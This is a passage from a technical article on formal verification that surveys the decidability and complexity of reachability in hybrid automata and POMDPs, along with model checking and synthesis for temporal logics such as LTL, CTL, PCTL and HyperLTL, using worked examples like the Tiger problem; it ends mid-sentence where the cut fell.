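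The result is surprising, because a limited time can contain an unlimited number of switches. Krishna and Trivedi give the example of a bouncing ball. If the ball is dropped from 10 metres and keeps half its speed at each bounce, it bounces infinitely many times in about 4.3 seconds in the model.

The proof limits how many switches the verifier has to consider. It rewrites the automaton so that every variable stays between 0 and 1 and returns to 0 whenever a guard checks that it equals 1. A variable that rises by at most *r* per second takes at least 1/*r* seconds to get from 0 to 1, so *k* variables can pass at most *k* × *r* × *T* of these checks in *T* seconds. For three variables, a top rate of 2 and ten seconds, the limit is 60.

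The number of other switches has no such limit, but the proof merges repeated loops into fewer, longer ones that leave the variables with the same final values. So if any run reaches the target in time, a run with a limited number of switches does too. A formula that uses only addition and comparison of real numbers can describe all runs within that limit, and an algorithm can decide whether such a formula has a solution.

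This can still take a very long time to compute. Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2012) proved in *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time, and its hardest problems, including this one, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

Even with a time limit, the problem is undecidable if variables can both rise and fall, or if guards can compare variables (*diagonal constraints*), because the automaton can then run a program faster and faster. With rising and falling variables, it finishes successive steps at 3/4, 15/16 and 63/64 of a second, so any number of steps fits into one second. With comparisons, the halving procedure in the table takes *d* seconds, so successive additions to a counter take 1 second, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and total less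 than two seconds. Doubling would slow the program down, so Brihaye and colleagues represent each counter as the difference between two counters that only grow.

Real controllers cannot switch faster and faster forever. If switches are at least a tenth of a second apart, an hour contains at most about 36,000 of them. If the rates also stay within fixed ranges, a formula can describe every possible run, even with falling variables and comparisons. Reachability within the hour is then decidable, although the formula may be far too large to solve in practice.

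### What engineers give up

Another decidable class limits the order of events. *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (Krishna, Mathur and Trivedi, 2013) arranges the modes into a sequence of phases. Within a phase, the system can switch freely between modes with constant rates, but it cannot return to a phase it has left. This suits a robot that crosses a series of rooms, but not a controller that must repeat a cycle. Adding one unrestricted clock makes reachability undecidable again.

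| Class | Difficulty of reachability | What the model has to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | PSPACE-complete | Distance, temperature and anything else that does not advance like a clock; clocks that pause |
| Initialized rectangular automata | PSPACE-complete | A variable's exact value after its range of rates changes; comparisons between variables |
| Weak singular hybrid automata | NP-complete | Returns to an earlier phase; guards and resets within a phase; uncertain rates |
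| Rectangular automata with non-negative rates and a time limit | NEXPTIME-complete | Everything after the limit; quantities that fall; comparisons between variables |

Some of these losses are easy to avoid. If the thermostat switches at exactly 19 and 21 degrees, the modeller can add a reset to 19 or 21 at each switch without changing the model's behavior, and the model then counts as initialized. The modeller can also represent fuel without a falling variable by tracking the amount used instead of the amount left.

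The car is harder to model because the gap to the obstacle closes at the car's current speed, and none of the four classes lets one variable's rate depend continuously on another variable. The modeller can divide the speed into bands of 5 metres per second and give the gap a range of rates in each band. An initialized automaton must then reset the gap whenever the car changes bands. To do this safely, the modeller can divide the road into five-metre stretches and let the gap restart anywhere within its current stretch. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second to a stop changes bands three times, so the gap in the model may end up to 15 metres shorter than the real one. The proof then works only if the car starts braking that much earlier. One-metre stretches reduce the difference to 3 metres but require about five times as many transitions.

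Engineers who cannot accept such losses can keep the richer language and give up full automation, for example by guiding the proof themselves in differential dynamic logic (dL).

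## What can be verified when the true state is hidden?

Hybrid automata have infinitely many states because their variables are continuous. A model with only a few states poses a similar problem when its state is hidden, because the controller has to track the probability of each state, and those probabilities can take infinitely many values.

### From hidden states to beliefs

In a POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations, *T*(*o*, *q*′ | *q*, *a*) is the probability that the system moves to state *q*′ and the controller receives observation *o* after taking action *a* in state *q*. An MDP is the special case in which the observation always identifies the new state.

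The controller's belief *b* gives each state *q* a probability *b*(*q*). After action *a* and observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

*b*′(*q*′) = [ Σ *b*(*q*) · *T*(*o*, *q*′ | *q*, *a*) ] / Pr(*o*)

The sum runs over every state *q* the system might have come from. Pr(*o*) is the overall probability of receiving *o*, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The usual small example is the Tiger problem, from 1998. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the controller can either listen or open a door. Suppose listening points to the correct door 85 per cent of the time. The controller starts with a belief of 0.5 for each door and hears the tiger on the left. Multiplying each belief by the probability of that signal gives 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 for the left door and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for the right. These add up to 0.5, so the belief in "left" rises to 0.425/0.5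 = 0.85. After a second signal from the left, the products are 0.7225 for the left door and 0.0225 for the right, and the belief rises to about 0.97. If the second signal comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

The belief sums up everything in the history that helps predict the future. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, called the *belief MDP*. The controller always knows its state in the belief MDP, but there are usually infinitely many states. The tiger has only two possible positions, yet the lead of "left" signals over "right" signals can be any whole number, and each lead gives a different belief. Some designers avoid the belief MDP by solving the ordinary MDP and averaging its results over the belief, which is roughly how the aircraft system ACAS X handles uncertain sensor readings.

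Suppose the controller wins if it opens the door without the tiger, and the game then ends. If it waits until one side leads by four signals, it wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Waiting for a longer lead can bring the probability of winning as close to 1 as desired, but no policy wins with certainty. The *value* of a POMDP is the highest probability of success that policies can achieve or get arbitrarily close to, so the value here is 1.

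### How hard each question is

Hiding the state makes some questions much harder than others. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, and Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, collect the main results:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| MDP: what is the highest probability of reaching a target? | Polynomial time |
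| POMDP with a fixed number of steps: can a policy earn a given total reward? | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP with discounted rewards: what is the highest expected total? | An algorithm can approximate it to any precision |
| POMDP: can a policy reach the target with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete |
| POMDP: can policies get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | Undecidable |
| POMDP: what is the highest probability of reaching a target, with no time limit? | No algorithm can compute or approximate it |

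Discounting makes later events count for less, so a verifier can ignore the distant future. If each step reduces the weight of a crash by 1 per cent, crashes after the first 460 steps change the result by less than 0.01. Discounting is a poor fit for safety because, at ten steps a second, a crash one minute from now would count for about a quarter of one per cent as much as a crash now.

The fourth and fifth questions look almost the same, but in the Tiger problem the answer to the fourth is no, because every policy has some chance of opening the wrong door, while the answer to the fifth is yes. An algorithm can decide the fourth question because the answer depends only on which states are possible, and a finite model has finitely many sets of possible states. The answer to the fifth depends on the probabilities themselves.

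### Why no algorithm can approximate the value

In 2003, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved the result in the last row using *probabilistic finite automata*. Such an automaton reads a word one letter at a time, and each letter moves it at random between finitely many states. It accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state.

Any such automaton can be converted into a POMDP. Each letter becomes an action, and every action produces the same uninformative observation. An extra action, "stop", leads to the target from an accepting state and to a dead end from any other. The controller learns nothing from its observations, so it can only choose a sequence of letters, and choosing among words at random cannot beat the best word. The POMDP's value is therefore the highest acceptance probability that any word can achieve or approach. An algorithm that approximated POMDP values would also approximate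 this probability.

The hard automata come from Condon and Lipton's *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (1989), which extends a method for comparing two numbers too large for the automaton to remember. *The unbounded power of randomness* (2009) traces the method to Rusins Freivalds, who showed in 1981 that a finite automaton with access to random numbers can recognise words made of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, if it can read the word repeatedly.

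Suppose there are *n* *a*'s and *m* *b*'s. A small counter first checks that *n* and *m* leave the same remainder when divided by 1,000, so they are either equal or at least 1,000 apart. The automaton then runs a contest between two very unlikely events:

- "Unequal" scores if the automaton tosses two coins for every *a* and they all land heads, or if it does the same for every *b* and they all land heads.
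- "Equal" scores if the automaton tosses one coin for every letter in the word and they all land heads. It gets two attempts.

If *n* = *m*, every attempt uses 2*n* coins, so both sides are equally likely to score. If the numbers differ, the attempt on the shorter block uses at least 1,000 fewer coins than an attempt on the whole word, so "unequal" is at least 2⁹⁹⁹ times as likely to score. The automaton repeats the contest until there have been ten rounds in which only one side scored, and accepts if "equal" won at least one of them. It accepts equal numbers with probability above 0.999 and almost never accepts unequal ones.

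Condon and Lipton's method turns this into a test of whether a program halts. The word now records a run of a two-counter machine, the kind of program that hybrid automata can imitate, with each counter value written as a row of identical letters. To check the record, the automaton can use random contests to compare the lengths of neighbouring rows. It reads the word only once, so the word repeats the record as often as the contests require. If the program halts, the automaton accepts some word with probability above 2/3. If the program never halts, every record that ends with "halt" contains a mistake, and the automaton accepts every word with probability below 1/3. Telling these two cases apart would solve the halting problem.

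*Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2025) cites a version with an even wider gap, in which, for any ε between 0 and 1/2, either some word is accepted with probability at least 1 − ε or every word is accepted with probability at most ε. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an error of less than 1/2 on every POMDP, and a program that always outputs 1/2 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2.

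A computer can still find lower bounds that approach the value by trying all plans of length one, then two, and so on. This works because any policy's chance of success within *k* steps approaches its full chance of success as *k* grows. If the value is above 1/3, the computer can confirm that. But it has no general way to find upper bounds that also approach the value.

### Staying safe is easier than reaching a goal

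Bertrand and colleagues proved that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of avoiding a bad state, to any precision, in every POMDP. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which is about maximising the probability of reaching a state, because a policy that maximises the chance of safety minimises the chance of reaching the bad state.

Their algorithm first finds every set of states for which some policy guarantees safety, given only that the true state is in the set. It then explores the belief MDP from the starting belief. When it reaches a belief that gives one of these sets a probability of at least 1 − ε, it stops exploring that branch and counts it as safe, which introduces an error of at most ε. From every other belief, every policy has at least a fixed probability β of reaching the bad state within a fixed number of steps, so the unresolved probability shrinks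 towards zero as the search continues.

In one example, a harmless state and a dangerous one produce the same signal until the system fails. As the signals continue, the belief in the harmless state rises from 1/2 to 4/5 to 13/14, but it never reaches 1, so a search that required certainty would never finish. With a tolerance of ε = 1/8, the search ends at the third signal, because 13/14 is more than 7/8.

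This argument fails when the objective is to reach a goal, because waiting can be useful. A controller in the Tiger problem can always listen once more, and an automaton can always read another copy of the record, so the unresolved probability need not shrink.

The safety algorithm always finishes, but it may take far too long. For a model with five states, ε = 0.01 and no transition probability below 0.002, the β in the proof is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷³. Bertrand and colleagues also point out that exact thresholds are undecidable, even for safety, so no algorithm can always determine whether some policy stays safe with probability at least 0.999. This matters less in practice, because an engineer can ask for an approximation within 0.0001 and require the result to exceed the threshold by some margin.

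### Building a policy and vetting one

An engineer designing a controller needs to know how safe the best policy is, and an algorithm can answer that approximately. The search also produces a policy close to the best. If that policy uses finite memory, it is easy to check. Combining the policy's memory with the model's states gives a finite Markov chain, and solving a set of linear equations gives the exact probability of a crash. For instance, if the model has 44 states and the controller has ten memory settings, the chain has at most 440 states.

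When the policy is unknown, a safety proof has to cover every policy that uses the available sensors. Suppose a company wants to install any controller its supplier may send, including future updates, and asks for proof that none could cause a crash with probability above one in a thousand. The verifier has to find the highest crash probability over all these policies. This is a reachability value, with the crash as the target, so no algorithm can approximate it for every POMDP. A search can find a dangerous policy if one exists, but if every policy is safe, it may run forever without proving it.

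A cautious verifier can assume that the unknown policy sees the true state. The problem then becomes an MDP, solvable in polynomial time. Extra information cannot lower the highest crash probability, so if the MDP's figure is acceptable, every policy with less information is acceptable too. *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited* reports that ordinary model checkers similarly overestimate what a system's components can achieve together when each makes choices with limited information, and that no algorithm can compute or approximate the true maximum.

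The overestimate can be very large. Suppose a dangerous machine unlocks only if someone enters a random four-digit code, with one attempt allowed. A policy that cannot see the code succeeds with probability 1/10,000, but in the MDP a policy can see the code and succeed every time. The company would have to reject a good lock or find an argument specific to it.

### Systems that sometimes reveal their state

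A POMDP is *revealing* if, whenever the system enters a state, the controller has a positive probability of receiving a signal that identifies that state for certain. Asadi and colleagues proved that an algorithm can approximate reachability values for revealing POMDPs in exponential time. They proved the same for *parity objectives*, a general class that includes the usual temporal-logic requirements.

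Once the system reveals its state, the controller no longer needs any earlier observations. If this happens with probability 0.05 at each step, the chance of 100 steps without a revelation is about 0.6 per cent. The proof uses these revelations to show that a long but finite number of steps is enough to approximate the value, and then approximates the best result within those steps.

Some real sensors report either the exact value they monitor or nothing, as *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) describes. A system with such sensors is revealing if together they cover the whole state and there is always some chance that they all report at once.

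The Tiger problem falls outside the class because no signal ever rules out either door. A car whose radar always has an error of a metre or two also falls outside it. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of an exact reading would satisfy the definition, which accepts any positive probability, but with no time limit it can change the answer completely. For example, if the controller in the Tiger problem cannot hear the tiger, it has to guess and wins with probability 1/2. If it also has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the tiger at each step, it can wait until it does and win with probability 1.

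### Systems that never lose track of the state

The Tiger problem belongs to the class of *posterior-deterministic* POMDPs, which Fijalkow and colleagues introduced in 2026. A POMDP is in this class if, for every state *q*, action *a* and observation *o*, there is at most one state *q*′ for which *T*(*o*, *q*′ | *q*, *a*) is above zero. Transitions can be random, but a controller that knows the current state must be able to work out the next one from its action and the observation. Once the controller knows the state, it knows it forever, and the number of states it considers possible never grows. The Tiger problem meets this condition because the tiger stays where it is while the controller listens. A car also meets the condition if its controller observes everything except which of three types of tyre is fitted, since the tyres do not change during the trip.

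Their theorem is that, for any posterior-deterministic POMDP, starting belief and ε > 0, an algorithm can compute a number within ε of the reachability value. It explores the tree of possible actions and observations, and uses three operations to avoid getting stuck:

- **Split.** Sometimes the controller can keep taking actions that never rule out any of the possible states, but whose observations have different frequencies in different states. By waiting long enough, it can tell those states apart with as much confidence as it likes. The algorithm therefore treats them as separate cases, as if the controller already knew which one was true. In the Tiger problem, this gives a value of 1 for each position of the tiger, and so 1 overall, without following any sequence of signals.
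- **Exit.** If the frequencies are the same in every possible state, waiting teaches the controller nothing, and it can reach only finitely many beliefs by doing so. The algorithm compares all the ways of leaving this situation and picks the best. For the deaf controller, these are opening the left door and opening the right door, and each wins with probability 0.5.
- **Cut.** A possibility can become less and less likely without ever disappearing. The algorithm deletes any state whose probability falls below ε/(2|*Q*|), where |*Q*| is the number of states. With ten states and ε = 0.01, that limit is 0.0005. Each state can disappear in this way only once along a branch, so the total error from cuts is at most ε/2.

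Splits and cuts reduce the number of possible states, so each branch can contain only a limited number of them. Exits can recur, but Fijalkow and colleagues show that the unresolved probability still shrinks at a known rate. Their algorithm takes triply exponential time in the worst case, roughly 2^(2^(2^n)) for an input of size n. They do not know whether a much faster one exists.

A version of the tiger problem in which the tiger may switch doors after each signal is outside the class, because a controller that knows where the tiger is can lose track of it one step later. If the controller sometimes sees the tiger's current position, this version is revealing, so neither class contains the other.

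Delayed observations usually break the condition too, because where the car was a second ago does not determine where it is now. But a system that reports its exact state after a fixed delay is still easy to analyse, because the verifier can treat the last reported state and the actions taken since then as a single visible state. With 44 car states, two actions and a delay of three steps, there are at most 44 × 2³ = 352 of these combined states once the first report has arrived. A model can therefore be tractable even if it falls outside both classes.

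### Bounds that may never meet

Most engineers will not check whether their model belongs to one of these classes. They can instead give it to a probabilistic model checker, a tool that computes probabilities for models such as MDPs. Fijalkow and colleagues describe how PRISM and Storm, two such tools, handle POMDPs. The tools build finite approximations of the belief MDP, by restricting beliefs to a grid or exploring only part of the belief MDP, and compute lower and upper bounds on the value.

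A lower bound only requires finding a policy and calculating how well it does. When the search stops at an unexplored belief, the tool can assume the policy fails from there on, or use the result of some simple policy. For an upper bound, the tool can assume the controller sees the true state from there on, which can only help it.

A grid gives an upper bound for a similar reason. Suppose the grid allows beliefs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 that the tiger is on the left, and the controller has a belief of 1/2. The tool can replace that belief with an even chance of 1/3 or 2/3, as if somebody had given the controller a hint. If the controller has to open a door immediately, its chance of winning is 1/2 without the hint and 2/3 with it, so the upper bound is correct but higher than the true value.

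The bounds can be very close in practice. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) tests Storm on Orchard, a children's game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The model has 22,469 states. When the players can see the trees, the best policy wins with probability about 0.631. Hiding the trees makes no difference, because the players can count the fruit they have picked. Volk and colleagues then change the game so that somebody secretly steals fruit before it starts, which makes winning easier but leaves the players unsure how much fruit remains. The best probability is now 0.66574 if the players can see the trees and 0.65986 if they cannot. For the version with hidden trees, Storm's lower and upper bounds agree to all five decimal places, although the calculation takes much longer than for the MDP, where the trees are visible.

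No tool can make the two bounds converge for every POMDP. If one could, a program could wait until the bounds were less than ε apart and report a number between them, which would approximate the value. The impossibility result rules this out. The deaf controller shows how an upper bound can get stuck. Its belief stays at 0.5 however many times it listens, and a tool that assumes the controller will see the tiger after the last explored step still gives an upper bound of 1, although the true value is 0.5. A tool that detects the repeated belief can solve this example, but in other models the beliefs never repeat.

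The bounds can be useful even if they do not meet. Suppose a specification requires every policy's crash probability to be at most 0.001. An upper bound of 0.0008 on the highest crash probability proves that the model meets the specification, and a lower bound of 0.002 proves that the model violates it. Bounds of 0.0005 and 0.003 prove neither. The engineer can then let the tool explore further or use a finer grid, but neither is guaranteed to settle the question.

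## How much does the language of the safety requirement cost?

Most of the results so far concern one kind of requirement, that a system reaches or avoids some set of states. Engineers often want to require more than this, such as that a car gives way soon after a pedestrian starts waiting at a crossing, or that its radio messages don't reveal where it is going. The languages for stating such requirements differ in expressive power, as modelling languages do, and the choice of language affects how hard verification is even if the model stays the same.

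### What will happen and what could happen

*Temporal logics* are languages for requirements about the order of events. A formula in *linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes a single run of a system, and a model meets the formula if every run of the model satisfies it. The main LTL operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). A formula in *computation tree logic* (CTL) describes a state and the possible futures that branch from it. In CTL, each temporal operator must come directly after A ("on every path from here") or E ("on some path from here").

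| Requirement | LTL | CTL |
|---|---|---|
| The car never crashes. | G ¬crash | AG ¬crash |
| Whenever a pedestrian waits, the car eventually gives way. | G (waits → F yields) | AG (waits → AF yields) |
| The car eventually parks for good. | F G parked | Not expressible |
| Wherever the car is, it could still reach a lay-by. | Not expressible | AG EF lay-by |

The obvious CTL version of the third requirement, AF AG parked, is too strong. Suppose a car parked outside a shop may either stay there forever or drive home once and stay parked there. In every run, the car is eventually parked for good. But AF AG parked requires every run to reach a point after which the car can no longer drive, and a car that stays outside the shop can always still leave. *Branching Time Versus Linear Time* (Katoen, 2019) lists the third requirement among those that no CTL formula can express.

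Suppose a car on a ring road can either circle forever or turn into a lay-by. The car meets the fourth requirement. If roadworks close the lay-by, the car can only circle forever, and the requirement fails. That run was already possible before the closure, so any LTL formula that was true of all the old runs is still true. Therefore, no LTL formula can match the requirement in both cases.

*CTL\** allows A or E in front of any combination of temporal operators, so it can express all four requirements. It can also express *strong fairness*, for example that if pedestrians wait at a crossing infinitely often, the car gives way infinitely often. LTL can express this too, but CTL cannot (Vardi 1998, *Linear vs. Branching Time*).

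### Labels and automata

A CTL model checker works from the inside of the formula outwards and labels the states where each part is true. For AG EF lay-by, it first labels the lay-by states, then repeatedly labels every state with a transition to a labelled state until there are none left to add. The labelled states are those that satisfy EF lay-by. The car cannot reach a lay-by from an unlabelled state, so the whole formula is false in every unlabelled state and in any state from which the car could reach one. Checking takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula.

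An LTL model checker looks for a run that breaks the formula. *LTL Model Checking* (Tripakis, 2019) outlines how the checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula, then combines it with the model. For G (waits → F yields), the automaton needs only two states. It starts in the first and may move to the second whenever a pedestrian is waiting and the car is not giving way. It can stay in the second only as long as the car does not give way. Combining the automaton with the 44-state car table produces at most 88 pairs of states. The requirement fails exactly if the search can reach a loop in which the automaton stays in its second state.

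The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, so the checking time is proportional to the size of the model times an exponential in the formula's length. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. CTL\* model checking is also PSPACE-complete, because a checker can replace each inner subformula that starts with A or E with a label and apply the LTL method to the rest.

Katoen argues that CTL is no more efficient than LTL for requirements that both languages can express, although these figures make CTL look easier to check. If a CTL formula has an LTL equivalent, deleting every A and E produces one, so the LTL version is never longer and can be much shorter. For example, a requirement might rule out any route on which a robot visits each of *n* rooms exactly once. An LTL formula of polynomial length can express this. The obvious CTL formula lists every possible order of visits, of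 which there are 3,628,800 for ten rooms, and no CTL formula of polynomial length can express the requirement unless P = NP.

A language that allows shorter formulas can also be harder to check, even if it can't express anything more. In CTL⁺, a single A or E can apply to several temporal operators combined with "and", "or" and "not". Every CTL⁺ formula has a CTL equivalent, though sometimes an exponentially longer one. Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2001), in *Model checking CTL+ and FCTL is hard*, proved that checking CTL⁺ is complete for a class that contains NP, whereas checking CTL takes only polynomial time.

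### State explosion

Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2002) point out in *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking* that in practice the formula is usually short and the model huge. Engineers describe a model as a set of variables or components, and the number of states multiplies with each one. This growth is called *state explosion*. Thirty yes-or-no variables give over a billion states, and three 32-bit integers give 2⁹⁶, more than 10²⁸. Six cars that each follow the 44-state table have about 7.3 billion joint states.

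LTL model checking, CTL model checking and plain reachability are all PSPACE-complete in the length of such a description. CTL therefore loses its apparent advantage, and an engineer who asks only whether the car can crash faces the same worst case.

If the number of components *k* is fixed, a search takes polynomial time, but *k* appears in the exponent. Doubling the size of each car's table, for all six cars, multiplies the number of joint states by 64. Demri and colleagues found strong evidence that no algorithm for any of the problems they studied, including reachability, has an exponent that does not grow with *k*.

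Memory is less of a problem in theory. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 1999) showed that CTL and CTL\* checking needs only memory polynomial in the length of a concurrent program, even though the program's full state table may be exponentially larger. Many tools instead store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compressed form that is often small but grows exponentially in the worst case.

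### Requirements with probabilities

*Probabilistic CTL* (PCTL) replaces A and E with bounds on probabilities. For example, P≥0.98 (F≤20 yields) means the car gives way within 20 steps with probability at least 0.98. On a Markov chain, a checker labels states as it does for CTL, but solves a set of linear equations for each unbounded F or U. On an MDP, it computes the highest or lowest probability over all policies. Both methods take polynomial time if the step limits are not too large.

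The standard method for MDPs considers each probability bound separately, so different policies may be the worst case for different bounds. A designer may instead want one policy whose behaviour satisfies an entire PCTL formula, including bounds nested inside other bounds. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (Chodil and Kučera, 2024) reports that such a policy may need unlimited memory, and that whether one exists is undecidable even for finite MDPs.

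LTL is difficult to check on MDPs for a different reason: guesses made by the automaton can make the calculated probability too low. Suppose an automaton has to guess whether a coin will land heads on the next toss. One of the two guesses is always right, which is enough when a checker is searching for a single bad run. In an MDP, the guess comes before the toss and is right only half the time. The checker therefore needs an automaton with little or no guessing, and removing the guesses can make it much larger. With a fully deterministic automaton, the size of the combined model can be doubly exponential in the length n of the formula, on the order of 2^(2^n).

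*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from about ten years earlier. The methods then available in the model checker PRISM translated one fairness requirement into an automaton with four states, and a combination of two into an automaton with over 10,000. The translation of a combination of three did not finish within a week. Newer translations avoid most of this growth, and Andriushchenko and colleagues now consider them about as scalable as translations that allow guessing. They would like researchers to turn from translation to models and applications, since few probabilistic models come with complex LTL requirements.

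### Requirements about real time

*Metric temporal logic* (MTL) adds time limits to LTL, so that G (waits → F[0,2] yields) requires the car to give way within two seconds. In continuous time, MTL can also require exact delays, such as an echo exactly one second after every radar pulse. This makes it undecidable whether a timed automaton, a model whose only variables are clocks, satisfies an MTL formula. Exact delays can force the pattern of events in one second to reappear in the next with a small change. A second can contain any number of events, so the pattern can store the counters of a two-counter machine.

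*Metric interval temporal logic* (MITL) forbids requirements that specify exact delays but allows ranges, such as 0.9 to 1.1 seconds. Rajeev Alur, Tomás Feder and Thomas Henzinger proved in the 1990s that checking timed automata against MITL is decidable, although it can take exponential memory. Engineers lose little from this restriction, because no instrument can confirm that a delay is exactly one second.

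*Signal temporal logic* (STL) adds comparisons between measured quantities and constants. The formula G[0,60] (gap ≥ 5) requires a gap of at least five metres for the next minute. Checking the formula against one recorded trip takes little computation, and the result can include a margin, which is 0.8 metres if the smallest gap was 5.8. Proving that an STL formula holds for every run of a hybrid model is much harder. "The gap is always above zero" is an ordinary safety property, so the undecidability results for hybrid automata apply to it.

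### Comparing several runs

Suppose the messages that a car sends on the motorway must not reveal which exit it will take. A violation consists of two trips in the same traffic with different exits and different messages, so no single trip can violate the requirement. Requirements that compare runs in this way are called *hyperproperties*, and seL4's proof that secrets do not leak establishes one. HyperLTL expresses them by adding "for every run" and "for some run" to LTL.

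To compare two runs, a checker can combine two copies of the model, which turns the 44-state car table into one with 1,936 states. Requirements that alternate between "for every run" and "for some run" are much harder to check, because each alternation can add another exponential to the complexity. *Synchronous Team Semantics for Temporal Logics* (2024) studies logics that evaluate a formula on a whole set of runs at once. These logics can express some useful hyperproperties and have simpler decision problems than HyperLTL. But evaluating CTL formulas on sets of runs raises the complexity of model checking from P-complete to PSPACE-complete.

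Probabilities make the problem undecidable. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Pontiggia, Macák and colleagues, 2025) introduced a language for requirements on several agents that act independently. In one example, two robots on a four-by-four grid cannot see each other and sometimes slip sideways. Both must reach a target, with a specified robot arriving first. The formula expresses the problem of choosing a separate policy for each robot to maximise the probability that their two runs together meet this requirement. Formulas can also require such a probability to meet a bound.

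Earlier undecidability proofs for similar languages used nested probability bounds or at least two separate bounds. Pontiggia and colleagues proved that one bound is enough for undecidability. Their proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which also make reachability in POMDPs undecidable. The model has two unconnected parts, and the actions in both are letters. The first part moves at random, like a probabilistic automaton, and the second has no randomness. The formula requires two policies, one for each part, that always choose the same letters and bring the first part to an accepting state with at least a given probability.

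The second policy never observes anything random, so its letters form a fixed word. The first policy can see the random states, but if it reacts to them by choosing a different letter, the two runs no longer match. Requiring the runs to match therefore has the same effect as hiding the states from the first policy. The question becomes whether the automaton accepts some word with high enough probability, which is undecidable.

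Pontiggia and colleagues can still solve many such problems by limiting each policy's memory, which leaves only finitely many policies to search. In one test, two robots try to meet on a large grid, and each robot's model has 216 states. Even if the robots could see each other, they would meet with probability at most 0.57. The best policies the tool found within an hour achieve 0.29 without memory and 0.56 with one bit of memory. The second result is very close to the upper bound, so undecidability does little harm in this case.

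### Contradictory requirements and automatic design

Model checking tests whether a given model meets a requirement. *Satisfiability* is the question of whether any model could meet it. If none could, the requirement contradicts itself, which engineers would like to know before they build anything. Deciding satisfiability is as hard as model checking for LTL, but harder for CTL and CTL\*. It is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL\*, where 2EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

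For PCTL, satisfiability is undecidable, even though checking a given model is easy. Part of the difficulty is that some PCTL requirements have only infinite models. One such requirement is that the car has some chance of never breaking down, although a breakdown always remains possible. In a finite model, the chance of a breakdown within some fixed number of steps would never fall below a certain minimum, so the car would be certain to break down eventually. In an infinite model, the risk at each step can shrink from 1/4 to 1/8 to 1/16 and so on, which leaves about a 58 per cent chance that the car never breaks down.

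Even when infinite models are allowed, satisfiability is decidable (EXPTIME-complete) if formulas can only state whether probabilities are zero, positive, one or below one. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (Chodil and Kučera, 2025) shows that with other thresholds, a formula can simulate a two-counter machine, which makes the problem undecidable. The proof represents each counter value as a pair of probabilities, and a fixed function turns the pair for *n* into the pair for *n* + 1.

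A PCTL formula depends only on averages over the possible next states, so a mixture of wrong pairs could have the same average as the right pair and satisfy the formula. Chodil and Kučera choose pairs that form the corners of a convex shape and rule out any pairs outside it. A corner is never the average of other points in the shape, so no mixture of wrong pairs can average to the right one.

Chodil and Kučera call PCTL satisfiability "highly undecidable". No algorithm can confirm every "yes" answer in finite time, or every "no" answer, so no proof system for PCTL formulas that are true in every model can be both sound and complete. If only finite models count, the problem is still undecidable, but it is semi-decidable because a computer can try models with one state, then two, and so on. Chakraborty and Katoen had already announced in *On the Hardness of PCTL Satisfiability* (2015) that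 the general problem is undecidable. Chodil and Kučera describe it as unresolved until their own work, so the earlier proof apparently did not settle the matter.

*Synthesis* means constructing a controller that meets a requirement whatever its environment does. *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input* (2024) studies this problem for controllers whose inputs may be unreliable. Its requirements are written in LTLf, which is LTL on finite runs and suits tasks that end. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, as are LTLf synthesis with reliable inputs and synthesis from ordinary LTL. The paper also compares three methods experimentally. The one with by far the worst theoretical bound performs best, so worst-case complexity is a poor guide to which tool to try first.

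| Question | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Does a finite model meet a CTL formula? | P-complete | Katoen |
| Does a finite model meet an LTL or CTL\* formula? | PSPACE-complete | Katoen |
| The same for LTL or CTL, if the input lists the model's components | PSPACE-complete | Demri and colleagues |
| How likely is an MDP to satisfy an LTL formula? | Combined model can be doubly exponential in the formula | Pontiggia and colleagues |
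| Does an MDP meet a probabilistic hyperproperty with one probability bound? | Undecidable | Pontiggia and colleagues |
| Can one policy for an MDP satisfy a whole PCTL formula? | Undecidable | Chodil and Kučera |
| Does an LTL formula have any model? | PSPACE-complete | Katoen |
| Does a CTL formula have any model? | EXPTIME-complete | Katoen |
| Does a CTL\* formula have any model? | 2EXPTIME-complete | Katoen |
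| Does a PCTL formula have any model? | Undecidable | Chodil and Kučera |
| Can a controller guarantee an LTL formula on finite runs? | 2EXPTIME-complete | *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input* |

Researchers still develop tools for synthesis from full LTL, such as *SemML 2.0* (2026). Another approach is to use a fragment of LTL designed to make synthesis cheap. The best known is *generalised reactivity of rank 1*, or GR(1), which Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced in 2006. Apart from rules about the starting state and about single steps, a GR(1) requirement has the form

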